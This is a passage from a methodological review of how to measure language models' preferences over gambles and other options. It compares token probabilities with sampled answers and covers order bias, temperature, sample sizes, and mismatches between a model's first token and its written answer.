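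Low order bias on factual questions is weak reassurance about close menus, because a question to which the model knows the answer resembles a menu with one clearly better portfolio. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer through all four positions on MMLU and compared accuracy. For models asked to answer directly without examples, the gap between the best and worst positions was 15.3 percentage points for Qwen3 1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Larger models mostly did better, though not always. Choices of taste look more like close menus. In the 27 sets of choices between two texts examined in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), order decided from 8% to 84% of items, with a median of 40%.

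### Bias that changes from menu to menu

The table suggests that measuring the bias once and subtracting the same amount everywhere is risky. It gives the average bias towards label A, in log-odds, on the estimation menus (200 for Llama 3.1 8B and 680 for every other model) and on menus that Buchanan and Foster drew at random from the same grid (averaged over ten draws). It then gives the share of choices that depended on the order of the options.

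| Model | Bias, estimation menus | Bias, random menus | Order decides, trade-offs | Order decides, near indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | +1.38 | +1.60 | 16% | 39% |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.30 | −0.99 | 20% | 53% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.57 | −0.72 | 4% | 36% |
| Ministral 3 8B | +0.38 | +0.36 | 9% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.72 | +0.79 | 18% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.17 | +0.12 | 14% | 38% |
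| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.59 | +0.56 | 15% | 59% |

Qwen3 8B leans towards A on one set of menus and towards B on the other, so a constant taken from the random menus would make the estimates from the first set worse. The other models' average biases look stable across the two sets, but bias can also vary within a set. When Buchanan and Foster sorted the random menus into thirds by how close the choice was, the average bias of Gemma 2 differed by 0.90 between the highest and lowest thirds, and that of Gemma 4 by 0.85. The difference was at most 0.10 for the two Llama models, so a constant may be good enough for them.

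Menus with two identical options can be used to detect order bias, but they are an especially poor source for the constant because they don't indicate how much bias to remove from other menus. Gemma 4's near-total preference for one label on identical options implies an average gap of more than 10 in log-odds. Subtracting a bias of 10 from its trade-off menus would make no sense, since order decided only 4% of them.

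Swapping every menu avoids the problem, because each pair of readings gives the bias for that menu. Buchanan and Foster do this for the open-weight models. For the commercial models, where they have only sampled answers, they fit one constant for label A across all menus. If the bias of those models varies from menu to menu as much as Gemma 2's does, some of it remains in the data used to estimate the models' risk preferences.

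Even the menu-by-menu correction assumes that the bias is the same before and after the swap. If the bias towards A is 1.5 when A is the sure option and 0.5 when A is the gamble, half the difference overstates the preference for the sure option by 0.5. A researcher can't detect this from two readings, which are just enough to solve for one preference and one bias. They can instead repeat some of the menus where the model is closest to indifferent, using other labels or listing B first, and check whether the corrected preferences agree. If these differ by 0.5, a corrected preference of 0.3 on a single menu does not establish which option the model favours.

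## When token probabilities match answer frequencies, and how many samples that takes

For many commercial models, researchers can get only counts of sampled answers. Comparing those counts with another model's option probabilities makes sense only if, with enough samples, each option's share of the answers would approach the sampled model's probability for that option.

Token probabilities match answer frequencies when the answer is a single token sampled at temperature 1. In the earlier menu, label A (the sure 40) had a probability of 0.38, label B (the gamble) 0.57 and all other tokens 0.05. Over many queries, about 57% of the sampled answers will therefore be B, 38% A and 5% something else. Discarding the unreadable 5% leaves B with 57/95, or 60%, of the answers. This equals B's option probability, because rescaling the label probabilities also excludes the other tokens.

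Token probabilities match answer frequencies only if the sampler can pick any token and each query runs in a fresh session, so that no answer influences the next. Under these conditions, the frequencies converge to the token probabilities as the number of samples grows. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) describes token probabilities as a potentially good approximation of answer frequencies.

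Reading token probabilities can take far fewer queries than sampling answers. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities for 126 pairs of moral violations, each in two orders, which takes 252 queries per model. Sampling would need about 900 answers per prompt, or about 227,000 queries per model, to tell 88% from their 90% threshold with a standard error of one percentage point.

### Answers that begin with other words

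A model that answers freely often writes a few words before it names an option. Sun and Zhang therefore use the first token that settles the choice, which they call the pivot token. When GPT-4o wrote "I would choose" and then a brand of diapers, the pivot was usually the "P" of Pampers or the "H" of Huggies. It was the sixth token on average, but its position varied from run to run.

Suppose a model's reply opens with A 30% of the time, with B 20% of the time and with formatting asterisks 50% of the time. After the asterisks, it answers A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time. The option probability of A at the first token is 60% (0.30 / 0.50), but A makes up only 50% of sampled answers (0.30 + 0.50 × 0.40). At the pivot, the option probability of A is 60% in the half of runs that open with an answer and 40% in the half that open with asterisks, so its average matches the answer frequency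 of 50%.

Sun and Zhang prove that this holds in general. Let G be the text before the pivot token in a given run, and let b be the option probability of A at that point.

1. Given G, and given that the next token settles the choice, that token is A with probability b. This is just the definition of an option probability.
2. Average both sides over every text G that can precede a pivot, weighting each by how often it does. The average of b is then equal to the average, over G, of the probability of choosing A given G.
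3. By the law of total expectation, averaging a conditional probability over everything it is conditional on gives the overall probability. The average of b is therefore the probability that a run chooses A.

The weights in step 2 come from openings that the model writes itself. A prefill such as "I choose Option" fixes G, so it gives the option probability after that opening alone, which may differ from the frequency among free answers. The pivot must also determine the final choice. If a reply says that Pampers is cheaper but ends by choosing Huggies, the first brand name is not the pivot (a later section covers such mismatches).

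The proof covers repeated runs of one prompt, so it doesn't apply to averages over different prompts. Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's option probabilities over six levels of severity and two orders. Gemini's averages were consistent with a mixture of stable rankings, even though none of its 12 separate sets of choices was.

### What breaks the equality

A temperature other than 1 changes the frequencies. With one token per label, an option probability p becomes

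p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

At a sampling temperature of T = 0.5, an option with a probability of 0.70 has an answer frequency of about 0.84, or 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09). A researcher who knows the temperature can recover the log-odds of the original probability by multiplying the log-odds of the answer frequency by T.

The reversal fails when a label has several variants, because a low temperature also shifts probability toward the most likely variant of each label. In the earlier example, B's 0.57 was split into 0.52 and 0.05, and A's 0.38 into 0.30, 0.05 and 0.03. At T = 0.5, B's answer frequency is 74.5%, higher than the 69% the formula predicts, because a larger share of B's probability is on a single token.

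No simple formula corrects for temperature when answers run to several tokens. Suppose that at T = 1 a model opens its reply with "I" 70% of the time and "Since" 30% of the time, then picks the gamble 80% of the time after "I" and 20% after "Since". Overall, it picks the gamble 62% of the time. At T = 0.5, "I" becomes more common and the choice after each opening becomes more decisive, so the frequency rises to 80%. Reversing the temperature with the single-token formula gives 67% instead of 62%. Averaging the T = 1 option probabilities over the runs sampled at T = 0.5 gives 71%, because 84% of those runs open with "I" instead of 70%.

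Sun and Zhang tried temperatures from 0 to 1.8 with Pampers priced at 31 cents. At temperatures below 1, sampled choices overstated the share of Pampers, the more popular brand at that price, while the average option probability stayed close to its level at temperature 1. Above 1, both measures moved towards an even split, but sampled choices moved more. Beyond 1.8, GPT-4o began to write nonsense.

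Researchers sometimes lower the temperature to make answers more repeatable. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this unless they are studying the low temperature itself. In one of his examples, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between one third and 1 across the questions of a true-or-false test. The average score is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature would similarly shift the average share of gambles chosen in a risk study.

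Truncated sampling removes unlikely tokens. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) explains that top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold, then rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. With a threshold of 0.95, a label with a probability of 0.96 is the only token left, so the model gives the same answer every time. For a model with a = 0.8 and k = 20 that puts all its probability on the two labels, this happens when the sure amount is below about 27 people or above about 58. Between those amounts, both labels remain and their probabilities don't change. Buchanan and Foster therefore set top-p to 1, which keeps every token.

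Discarding answers is harmless only if an answer's chance of being discarded is unrelated to the choice it gives. Suppose a model picks the gamble 60% of the time but adds a warning to a quarter of those answers, and the researcher's software cannot read answers with warnings. Of every 100 answers, 45 for the gamble and 40 for the alternative remain, so the gamble's measured frequency falls to 53%. The researcher has to read some of the discarded answers to detect this, because counting them does not show which option they chose.

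### Why counting takes more runs

Averaging option probabilities and counting choices lead to the same number, but counting is noisier. If a choice of A counts as 1 and any other choice as 0, Sun and Zhang show that

variance of the choice = variance of b + average of b(1 − b)

The option probability b varies only because runs begin differently. The last term is the extra randomness from drawing the pivot token, which researchers avoid by reading b directly. In the asterisks example, b is either 0.6 or 0.4, so its variance is 0.01, while the variance of the choice is 0.25. Counting choices therefore takes 25 times as many runs as averaging b for the same precision. With a one-token answer, b is essentially fixed, so a single reading is at least as precise as any number of samples.

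Sun and Zhang describe the option probability as converging faster than the answer frequency. But both errors shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs, so the option probability's advantage is a constant factor. The size of that factor depends on how much uncertainty about the answer remains at the pivot.

### The diaper experiment

To measure the advantage, Sun and Zhang asked GPT-4o to choose between Pampers, Huggies and neither. They kept Huggies at 30 cents per diaper and varied Pampers from 25 to 40 cents in one-cent steps, with 1,000 runs at each price. GPT-4o almost always chose Pampers when it cost less than Huggies, and about half the time when Pampers cost 34 cents.

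The average shares from the two measures were almost identical at every price. Averaged over the 16 prices, the variance was 0.1109 for choices and 0.0046 for option probabilities, a ratio of 24.

They then fitted a logit choice model to 13 of the prices, with each brand's utility equal to a constant plus a coefficient times its price. Using all 1,000 choices per price, they estimated a benchmark coefficient of −0.463, so each extra cent lowered the log-odds of Pampers against Huggies by 0.463. To test smaller samples, they drew a few runs per price at random and refitted the model, repeating this 1,000 times for each number of runs. The table gives the average coefficient, with its standard deviation across the draws in brackets.

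| Runs per price | From choices | From option probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8.754 (19.488) | −0.468 (0.046) |
| 2 | −0.846 (2.522) | −0.466 (0.035) |
| 3 | −0.549 (0.533) | −0.465 (0.027) |
| 100 | −0.464 (0.022) | −0.463 (0.005) |

Getting within 10% of the benchmark in 95% of draws took 5 runs per price with option probabilities and 93 with choices. Getting within 5% took 16 and 383 runs, respectively.

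The coefficient of −8.754 probably comes from draws in which GPT-4o always chose Pampers up to some price and Huggies above it. A logit curve fits such data better the steeper it gets, so the best-fitting coefficient is infinite and the software stops at some large number. Option probabilities avoid this problem because they change gradually with the price. A risk study has a similar problem when every sampled answer agrees, which a later section covers.

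However, the usual formula for standard errors overstates the uncertainty in coefficients fitted to option probabilities, because it treats a probability of 0.7 as if it were as noisy as a yes-or-no answer. With a single run per price, the software reported an average standard error of 0.264 for the coefficient, but the estimates varied by only 0.046. Researchers should instead estimate the uncertainty by redrawing runs, as Sun and Zhang did for the figures in brackets.

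When runs were few, a model fitted to option probabilities also predicted GPT-4o's choices at the three remaining prices better than a model fitted to choices. With one run per price, the mean absolute errors were 0.046 for option probabilities and 0.070 for choices. With 100 runs, choices did slightly better, at 0.044 against 0.046. Sun and Zhang tested only whether choices predicted worse, so their test could not detect this improvement. The difference is tiny, but option probabilities have no advantage in prediction once there are plenty of runs.

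The factor of about 20 comes from one model and one kind of purchase, with answers that usually named a brand within a few words, so it should not be applied to a risk study with longer answers.

### When reasoning has already settled the answer

Suppose a model reasons before it answers and picks the gamble in 60% of runs. Its reasoning has usually determined the choice before it reaches the label, so the option probability of the gamble is 0.99 in some runs and 0.01 in the others. The variance of the option probability is then 0.230, compared with 0.240 for the choice, so using the probability instead of the choice reduces the number of runs needed for the same precision by only about 4%.

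Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much writing an explanation concentrates a model's final probabilities. They asked models to judge which of two texts was better, either directly or after writing a brief explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's judgement on one set of texts was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one. For Llama 3.1 8B it fell only from 0.318 to 0.215, so a weaker model's probabilities may remain spread out even after an explanation. The study generated one explanation per question by always taking the most likely next token, so these figures don't show how much the judgement would vary between explanations.

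A risk study needs to measure how a model's answers vary between reasoning runs. An option probability of 0.99 after one reasoning text shows that the answer follows from that text, but it isn't evidence of a strong preference for the gamble, because the next run may end at 0.01. With such a model, 20 separate runs give about as much information as 20 counted choices, even if the provider reveals every token probability. Sun and Zhang also note two practical problems: providers may hide the reasoning, and the pivot is hard to find when a model weighs several options in its text.

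### How many samples the log-odds need

A frequency from n samples has a standard error of sqrt(p(1 − p)/n). A small change in p changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. Multiplying the two gives the approximate standard error of the log-odds:

1 / sqrt(n p (1 − p))

| Option probability | Log-odds | Standard error, 20 samples | Standard error, 100 samples | Samples for a standard error of 0.25 | Chance that 20 samples all agree |
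|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 64 | under 0.001% |
| 0.80 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2.2 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 178 | 12% |
| 0.98 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 0.71 | 816 | 67% |

Unlike the standard error of the log-odds, the standard error of the frequency shrinks as the option probability moves away from 0.50. With 20 samples, it is 11 percentage points at a probability of 0.50 and 3 points at 0.98. When one option is much more likely than the other, few samples are therefore enough to report the share of risky choices, but not to estimate the log-odds of each menu. The formula is only a rough guide in the bottom row, because all 20 answers agree two times out of three, which makes the observed log-odds infinite.

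Order bias raises the number of samples needed. In the earlier example, a bias of 1.5 towards label A gave log-odds of 2.5 and 0.5 in the two orders. With 20 samples in each order, the corrected preference has a standard error of 0.48, compared with 0.36 without the bias. The bias moves one of the two log-odds further from zero, where each sample gives less information about its value. Reaching the same standard error as without the bias therefore takes about 1.8 times as many samples.

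### Dividing a fixed budget over menus

A researcher who fits one utility curve to all the menus does not need precise log-odds for each menu. Each answer matters for how much it adds to the estimates of a and k. Buchanan and Foster show that this contribution is proportional to p(1 − p) times a term for how strongly the log-odds respond to the parameter being estimated.

For the earlier model with a = 0.8 and k = 20, the amount of information an answer gives about a depends on the sure amount in the menu. When the sure amount is 20, the model picks the gamble 99% of the time, and it would do so about as often if a were slightly different. One answer with a sure amount of 40 gives as much information about a as roughly 21 answers with a sure amount of 20.

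Estimating the scale k requires different menus. At the switching point of 42 people, both options are equally likely whatever k is, so answers there provide no information about k. The most informative menus for k are those where the probability of choosing a given option is about 92% or 8%, which here means sure amounts of about 30 and 55.

These numbers depend on a and k, which the researcher does not yet know. Buchanan and Foster therefore recommend two waves of queries. The first spreads the queries widely to get rough estimates, and the second concentrates on menus near the estimated switching point. In their portfolio task, the second wave must still vary return and risk separately.

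Concentrating the answers on a few well-chosen menus can make the estimates much more precise. Suppose a researcher collects 380 answers, 20 on each of 19 menus, with sure amounts from 5 to 95 people in steps of 5. The standard error is about 0.026 for a and 2.4 for k. Dividing the 380 answers equally among three menus, with sure amounts of 30, 42 and 55, lowers these to about 0.016 and 1.9. With the original 19 menus, the researcher would need about 950 answers to estimate a as precisely.

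But with only three menus, the researcher may not notice if the power function is the wrong utility curve or if the first wave put the switching point in the wrong place, so part of the budget should stay on widely spread menus.

Buchanan and Foster collected 20 answers per menu and order, for a total of 16,000 queries per commercial model. They repeated each menu the same number of times to keep the models comparable, and acknowledge that this is generally not the most efficient design. They also give a formula for the number of repetitions such a design needs. In the 19-menu example, one answer per menu would in theory give a standard error of about 0.115 for a, so a target of 0.02 takes 34 answers per menu. Since the number depends on the unknown parameters, they suggest calculating it for a range of plausible values and using the largest result.

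Repeating a menu removes only the sampling noise and leaves any quirk of that menu in place. In Sun and Zhang's data, the share of Pampers rose slightly at 35 and 40 cents, even with 1,000 runs per price, perhaps because these are round numbers. Buchanan and Foster's utility function explains between 89% and 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' corrected log-odds. The remaining variation cannot be sampling noise, because Buchanan and Foster read those log-odds directly.

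Miller separates the two sources of error for a test with n questions and K answers to each:

variance of the average = (variance between questions + sampling variance / K) / n

If the total number of answers, n × K, is fixed, the variance from sampling is the same however the researcher divides them between questions and repeats, but the variance from differences between questions shrinks as n grows. In Miller's example, getting two answers per question instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, while doubling the number of questions halves it. Six answers per question cut it by five ninths, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

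For a risk study, answers to many slightly different menus near the switching point, such as sure amounts of 40, 41, 43 and 44, are more useful than hundreds of answers to a sure 42. Researchers still need repeated answers to estimate the option probability for a particular menu, for example to check its order bias. They should then cluster the standard errors by menu, because treating 20 answers to the same menu as 20 independent pieces of evidence about the utility curve makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

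A researcher who can read the log-odds directly should divide the budget differently, because one reading per menu and order is enough and lopsided menus no longer lose information to sampling. Buchanan and Foster's calculations for this case favour menus with large differences in return and risk, which are often the menus where 20 sampled answers would all agree. If a study uses the same menus for models with readable log-odds and models that can only be sampled, a mix of close and lopsided menus is safer than a set optimised for either kind of model.

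## When the first token and the written answer disagree

First-token probabilities measure how likely a reply is to begin with A or B. A chat model answering freely may instead begin with "Sure", decline to choose, or reason for a page before choosing, and any choice it makes then depends on all the text before it. Rescaling the probabilities of A and B to sum to one still gives a figure, such as 60% for the gamble, but it applies only to replies that begin with one of those labels, which the model would rarely write.

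The first token of a free reply is often just a matter of style, so a model can give it a probability near 1 without being certain of its answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely opening token an average probability of 0.995 on school mathematics problems. When the model was made to start with less likely tokens, down to the 20th most likely, it reached the correct answer almost as often.

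### The 2024 studies

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the first-token answer and the written answer disagree. They put 414 survey questions about public issues to three sizes of Llama 2 and three models from Mistral, asking each question ten times with the options shuffled. The first-token answer was the label with the highest probability, counting "Refused" as an option. To get the written answer, they trained a second model to classify the full reply as one of the options or a refusal. The models always wrote their most likely next token, so random sampling can't explain the disagreements.

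The first token and the written answer disagreed as much as 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B. The rate fell with model size, to 13.3% for the 70B version. Refusals accounted for much of the disagreement. The 7B model refused up to 51.4% of the questions in writing, and the 70B model refused fewer than 10%. In many other mismatches, the model chose an option in writing, but not the one its first token favoured.

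Telling the model to start its answer with a single letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six models. The mismatch was greater when the prompt also included an example ending in "Answer: C" than with the instruction alone, again for five of the six. With the example, Llama 2 70B's first-token answer was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% without it, while its written answers were spread more evenly. Including a sample answer in a risk study's prompt could shift the model's option probabilities in the same way.

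The disagreement extended beyond sensitive topics. On the MMLU exam questions, Llama 2 7B's first token and written answer differed 51.4% of the time. The model scored 41.0% when graded on its written answers and 34.9% when graded on its first tokens.

*Look at the Text*, by Wang and colleagues, returned to the exam questions with an instruction to give only a single letter. It added Google's Gemma 7B, which had a mismatch rate of 56.8% and scored 30.2% when graded by first token and 50.8% when graded by text. The mismatch rates for the other three models are identical to those in the earlier paper, so they are not a second measurement. Shuffling the options changed the written answers of Gemma and Llama 2 less than their first-token answers. For the two models with mismatch rates above 50%, the written answers also had less order bias than first-token answers corrected with PriDe, a method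 for estimating and removing a model's preference for particular labels.

The survey study also found written answers more consistent for five of the six models, but refusals may account for part of this. A model that refuses a question in all ten orders counts as perfectly consistent, although it has revealed no preference.

### What has changed since

All these models date from 2023 or early 2024. Newer ones can still put the label after the first token, but a prefill often fixes this, as an earlier section showed. Cappelletti and colleagues also compared prefilled first-token answers with freely written answers that other models had classified. On three sets of questions, the prefilled answers often scored as well as the written ones or better. Similar scores are weaker evidence than matching answers, because two methods that each score 80% can still differ on 40% of the questions.

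*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) compares each model's most probable rating with the rating it wrote, item by item, for general statements such as "birds fly". Qwen3-8B wrote its most probable rating for 95–99% of items, depending on the question. OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, did so for as few as 58%. Refusals are an unlikely cause, since every model put nearly all its probability on valid ratings. Checking only the total probability of the valid answers, as an earlier section recommended, would therefore not reveal this mismatch.

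Some of the disagreement has a technical explanation. Suppose a model writes numbers digit by digit and gives 75 a probability of 0.4, and 80, 85 and 88 a probability of 0.2 each. The most probable number is 75, but the most probable first digit is 8, so a model that always writes its most likely next token will never write 75. This can also happen when a model states a certainty equivalent. For some models, according to the study, the prompts for writing and for scoring also split into tokens slightly differently.

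*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) tested eight ways of recording answers on ten open-weight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. The models had to predict how particular Americans and Germans would answer political questions, so the results don't concern the models' own preferences, but they show how stable each method is when the options appear in reverse order or without letter labels. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement between these versions was 0.27 for first-token probabilities and 0.76 for free answers that the same model then sorted into options, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

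A third method, which made the model fill in a fixed form that accepted only valid options, did almost as well as free answers, at 0.74. This method also forces a choice, so forcing alone can't explain why the first-token answers were unstable.

None of these studies repeats the 2024 survey experiment on current models, so there is no up-to-date figure to set beside the 66%.

### Choices that exist only because the prompt demands them

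Even token probabilities read at the right position may describe a choice the model would not have made on its own. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B almost never refuse when a prompt requires a letter as the answer, even on questions they often refuse in free text.

Models can also avoid choosing without refusing to answer. In a 2026 paper on elicitation protocols, also called *Mind the Gap* but unrelated to the earlier one about spaces in prompts, 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked which of two things they preferred. They gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. These rates are too high to ignore, though they probably overstate how often the models would have declined to choose unprompted, because offering a neutral answer may invite it.

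The natural neutral reply to a money menu is that the choice depends on the user's savings. If the prompt allows only A or B, the model can't give that reply, and the option probability doesn't show how likely it would have been. A 60% probability for the gamble could then come from a model that leans slightly towards it, or from one that would nearly always have answered "it depends" if allowed.

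Researchers disagree about how forcing a model to choose from fixed options changes the results. Among the studies reviewed in *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, one found that forced choices were close to random after correction for order and label bias. Another found that the models' cultural alignment was stronger when they could answer freely, and a third found the two formats roughly consistent. Researchers studying risk preferences therefore can't take a correction from this literature and have to measure the effect on their own menus.

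### Telling the causes apart

A mismatch can arise because the researcher read the wrong position, because the prompt forced a choice, or because reasoning changed the choice. Three readings of the same menus usually show which it was:

1. **Forced label.** Use the study's own prompt, ending in a demand for a label. Record the option probability at the first token, along with the labels' total probability before rescaling.
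2. **Free text.** Remove the demand for a label, sample about 100 replies at temperature 1, and sort them by the choice they end with.
3. **Settling token.** In each free reply that makes a choice, find the token that settles it (Sun and Zhang's pivot token), read the option probability there, and average over the replies.

As the previous section explains, an option's average probability at the settling token should match the share of free replies that choose it, apart from sampling noise. If it doesn't, the researcher has probably picked the wrong token or misread some replies, and should fix that first.

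The table gives results for three hypothetical models that choose between $40 for certain and a 50% chance of $100. All three have a forced option probability of 60% for the gamble.

| Cause | Labels' total, forced prompt | 100 free replies: gamble / sure / no choice | Average for the gamble at the settling token | Text before the settling token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong position | 9% | 30 / 70 / 0 | 30% | "My choice is Option" |
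| Forced choice | 99% | 18 / 12 / 70 | 60% | A few words |
| Reasoning | 99% | 30 / 70 / 0 | 30% | Reasons for the choice |

The researcher read the first model's label at a point where the model would nearly always have written something else. If the researcher instead starts the model's reply with "My choice is Option" and reads the next token, the forced reading should fall to about 30%. The second model picks the gamble in 60% of the replies that contain a choice, the same rate as when it is forced to choose, but 70 of its 100 replies contain no choice.

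The third model changes its choice when it reasons. In single replies, the probability it gives an option at the token that settles its answer will mostly be close to 0% or 100%. To check that reasoning causes the change, the researcher can ask for a written answer without an explanation. If the model goes back to choosing the gamble about 60% of the time, reasoning made the difference. If it still does so only about 30% of the time, the likelier cause is the difference in wording between the forced and free prompts.

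Causes can also combine, and the check can establish less when many replies contain no choice. Suppose that 100 free replies contain 15 gambles, 35 sure options and 50 refusals. The gamble then has 30% of the choices, down from the forced 60%. Refusals could account for the whole drop, because if 45 of the 50 replaced a gamble, the model's underlying choices haven't changed. The replies are compatible with any underlying share of gambles from 15% to 65%.

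### Sorting replies and finding the settling token

The check depends on sorting the written replies correctly, and searching for label strings is a poor way to do it. *My Answer is C* reports that this method sorted only 55% of written survey answers correctly, compared with 99% for the paper's trained classifier. A current language model can also do the sorting, and the instructions in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) are a good template for preference questions. They tell the sorting model to judge a reply by its conclusion, not its opening, and to return A, B, "balanced" or "unclear". A reply that praises both options and then picks one counts as a choice, and a reply that ends with an even comparison counts as balanced. A risk study would do better to split "unclear" into refusals and unreadable replies.

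People should check a sample of the sorted answers, whatever method is used to sort them. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to sort open-ended replies onto a five-point scale and had two people rate 100 of them. GPT-4.1's rating differed from either person's by two or more points on only four replies.

The token that settles the answer is easiest to find when the reply has a fixed structure. In *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.3 70B gave their opinion in a labelled field, and the researchers read the probabilities at the field's first token. Two of the seven possible answers, "Strongly Agree" and "Strongly Disagree", begin with the same token, so the researchers scored the first two tokens of each together, in the same way as the complete answers described earlier.

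The settling token is harder to find in unstructured text. Asking the model to end with a line such as "Answer: A" makes it easier to find, but again requires the model to choose. Researchers can measure probabilities at the settling token in replies with such a line, and count refusals and neutral answers in a separate batch where the prompt doesn't ask for one.

With an open-weight reasoning model, "the first token" can mean two things. Ahnert and colleagues read the first token after the model had finished reasoning. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025), which uses first-token probabilities to detect boilerplate replies, inserted an empty reasoning block and read the token after it. On a menu of gambles, the first method gives something close to the settling-token reading, and the second gives a choice made without reasoning. A study that reports only "first-token probabilities" for such a model doesn't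 specify which of the two it measured.

For a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which returns only text and always reasons before answering, the only available check is to compare sampled labels with free replies. This can reveal forced choices, but it can't show how reasoning affected the choice, because the model never answers without reasoning.

### One token or a reasoned answer: the life-story study

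Researchers often change the prompt together with the reasoning setting. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tells models with reasoning turned off to respond with only "A" or "B", and tells models with reasoning turned on to take their time and finish with "Answer: A" or "Answer: B". Each prompt suits its models, but a difference between the two groups may come from the wording as well as the reasoning.

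*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) reports both kinds of answer from one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues wrote short biographies of fictional people, varied details such as income and age at death, and asked the model which of two lives it would prefer. They told it to take the role of an adult American and answer with only a letter. For the direct choice, they turned reasoning off and supplied the opening "I prefer the life of the person in Option", which the model had to complete with a single token. For the reasoned choice, they removed the opening and let the model reason at a medium setting before it gave its letter. They also showed the same 21,270 pairs of stories to a sample of Americans, so both kinds of answer can be compared with the same human choices.

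| | Direct choice | Reasoned choice |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with a person's choice on the same pair | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Correlation with the model's own repeated choice | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Value of a longer life in terms of income, compared with people's | about 45% higher | about 127% higher |
| Value of avoiding hardship at work, compared with people's | about 30% lower | about 75% higher |

The last two rows come from dividing each attribute's published regression coefficient by the one for income. Only the value placed on a longer life in the reasoned answers differs from people's by more than chance could explain.

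Reasoning made GPT-5.4 slightly better at predicting which life a person would choose, but moved its trade-offs between income and other attributes further from people's. Abdel Haq and colleagues conjecture that reasoning draws attention to the most salient facts in a story, which helps to predict choices, while weighing income against years of life may depend more on intuition. The missing opening may also have played a part. Utility curves are built from trade-offs too, so researchers studying risk can't assume that the reading that predicts choices better will also give the better curve. A later section covers how reasoning changes fitted risk aversion.

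The order of the stories also affected the two kinds of answer differently. The reasoned choices had an order bias in the same direction as people's and about 1.7 times as strong. The bias in the direct choices was in the opposite direction and about five times as strong as people's. A correction estimated from one kind of answer would therefore have increased the bias in the other.

### Which reading is the preference?

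Suppose a model picks the gamble 60% of the time when it must answer at once and 30% of the time after reasoning, and the check finds no error in either figure. Researchers disagree about which figure to call the model's preference.

Supporters of the immediate reading want to measure the model's disposition before it writes anything that could change it. Wasson and colleagues point out that a generated text is only one of many the model could have produced, while the full distribution covers every possible next token. That is a reason to use probabilities rather than single samples, but it doesn't settle where in the reply to read them. At the start of a free reply, the distribution mostly reflects the ways the reply might begin, and after a forced opening it describes a situation that few users create.

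A better argument is that immediate choices can be systematic. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked four models to choose between drugs, policies or software products that scored low, medium or high on four attributes. They fitted a simple regression to each model's choices and used it to predict new ones. On average across their published results, the predictions were right 83% of the time when the models chose without reasoning and 78% when they chose with it. Most of the gap comes from Ministral 3, which has separately trained versions for the two settings. For the other three models, the figures are 84% and 82%. The choices made without reasoning were therefore at least as systematic as the reasoned ones.

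The argument for using the written answer is that users receive it. If a customer's trading agent reasons before each order, the customer is exposed to the risk attitude in the agent's final choice, whatever the first token would have been. *My Answer is C* recommends inspecting the text for this reason. On this view, refusing or answering "it depends" is part of the model's behaviour, and removing such answers gives an inaccurate description of that behaviour.

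The written answer also varies with the reasoning setting, the instructions and the length of the reply. Free text is not always the more stable measure. *GYROval* cites a test by Shen and colleagues of ten models on the World Values Survey, in which scoring the probability of complete answers was more robust than generating text. The reasons a model gives are also weak evidence of what drove its choice. In Freedman and Toni's experiments, the attribute a model named as most important matched the one their regression identified only 61% of the time.

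Comparing models with people doesn't settle which answer to use, because the results are mixed and similarity to people is the wrong test for a study of the model's own risk preferences. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that models looked less similar to human respondents when they gave short answers than when they reasoned first. Ahnert and colleagues found no consistent benefit from reasoning, and in the life-story study the result depended on whether the researchers compared choices or trade-offs.

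Freedman and Toni draw on superficialism, the philosophical position that what a system believes depends on stable patterns in its behaviour and dispositions, whatever its internal architecture. If the same is true of preferences, neither the 60% nor the 30% has priority. Both describe how the model chooses under particular conditions, and the model has one risk preference only if a single pattern accounts for both. If no pattern does, claims about a trading agent need to be based on written answers collected at that agent's own settings. Forced labels can support claims about the model's immediate choices, but not about how it handles risk in general.

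## Whether option probabilities are calibrated

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 60% of the days when she gives a 60% chance of rain. Researchers test language models in the same way on exam questions, by comparing the probability a model assigns to its answers with how often those answers are correct. This test doesn't work for preferences, because if a model assigns a gamble an option probability of 60%, no later outcome can show whether the gamble was the correct choice.

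When researchers call option probabilities calibrated, they therefore mean that the probabilities agree with something other than a correct answer. There are three candidates:

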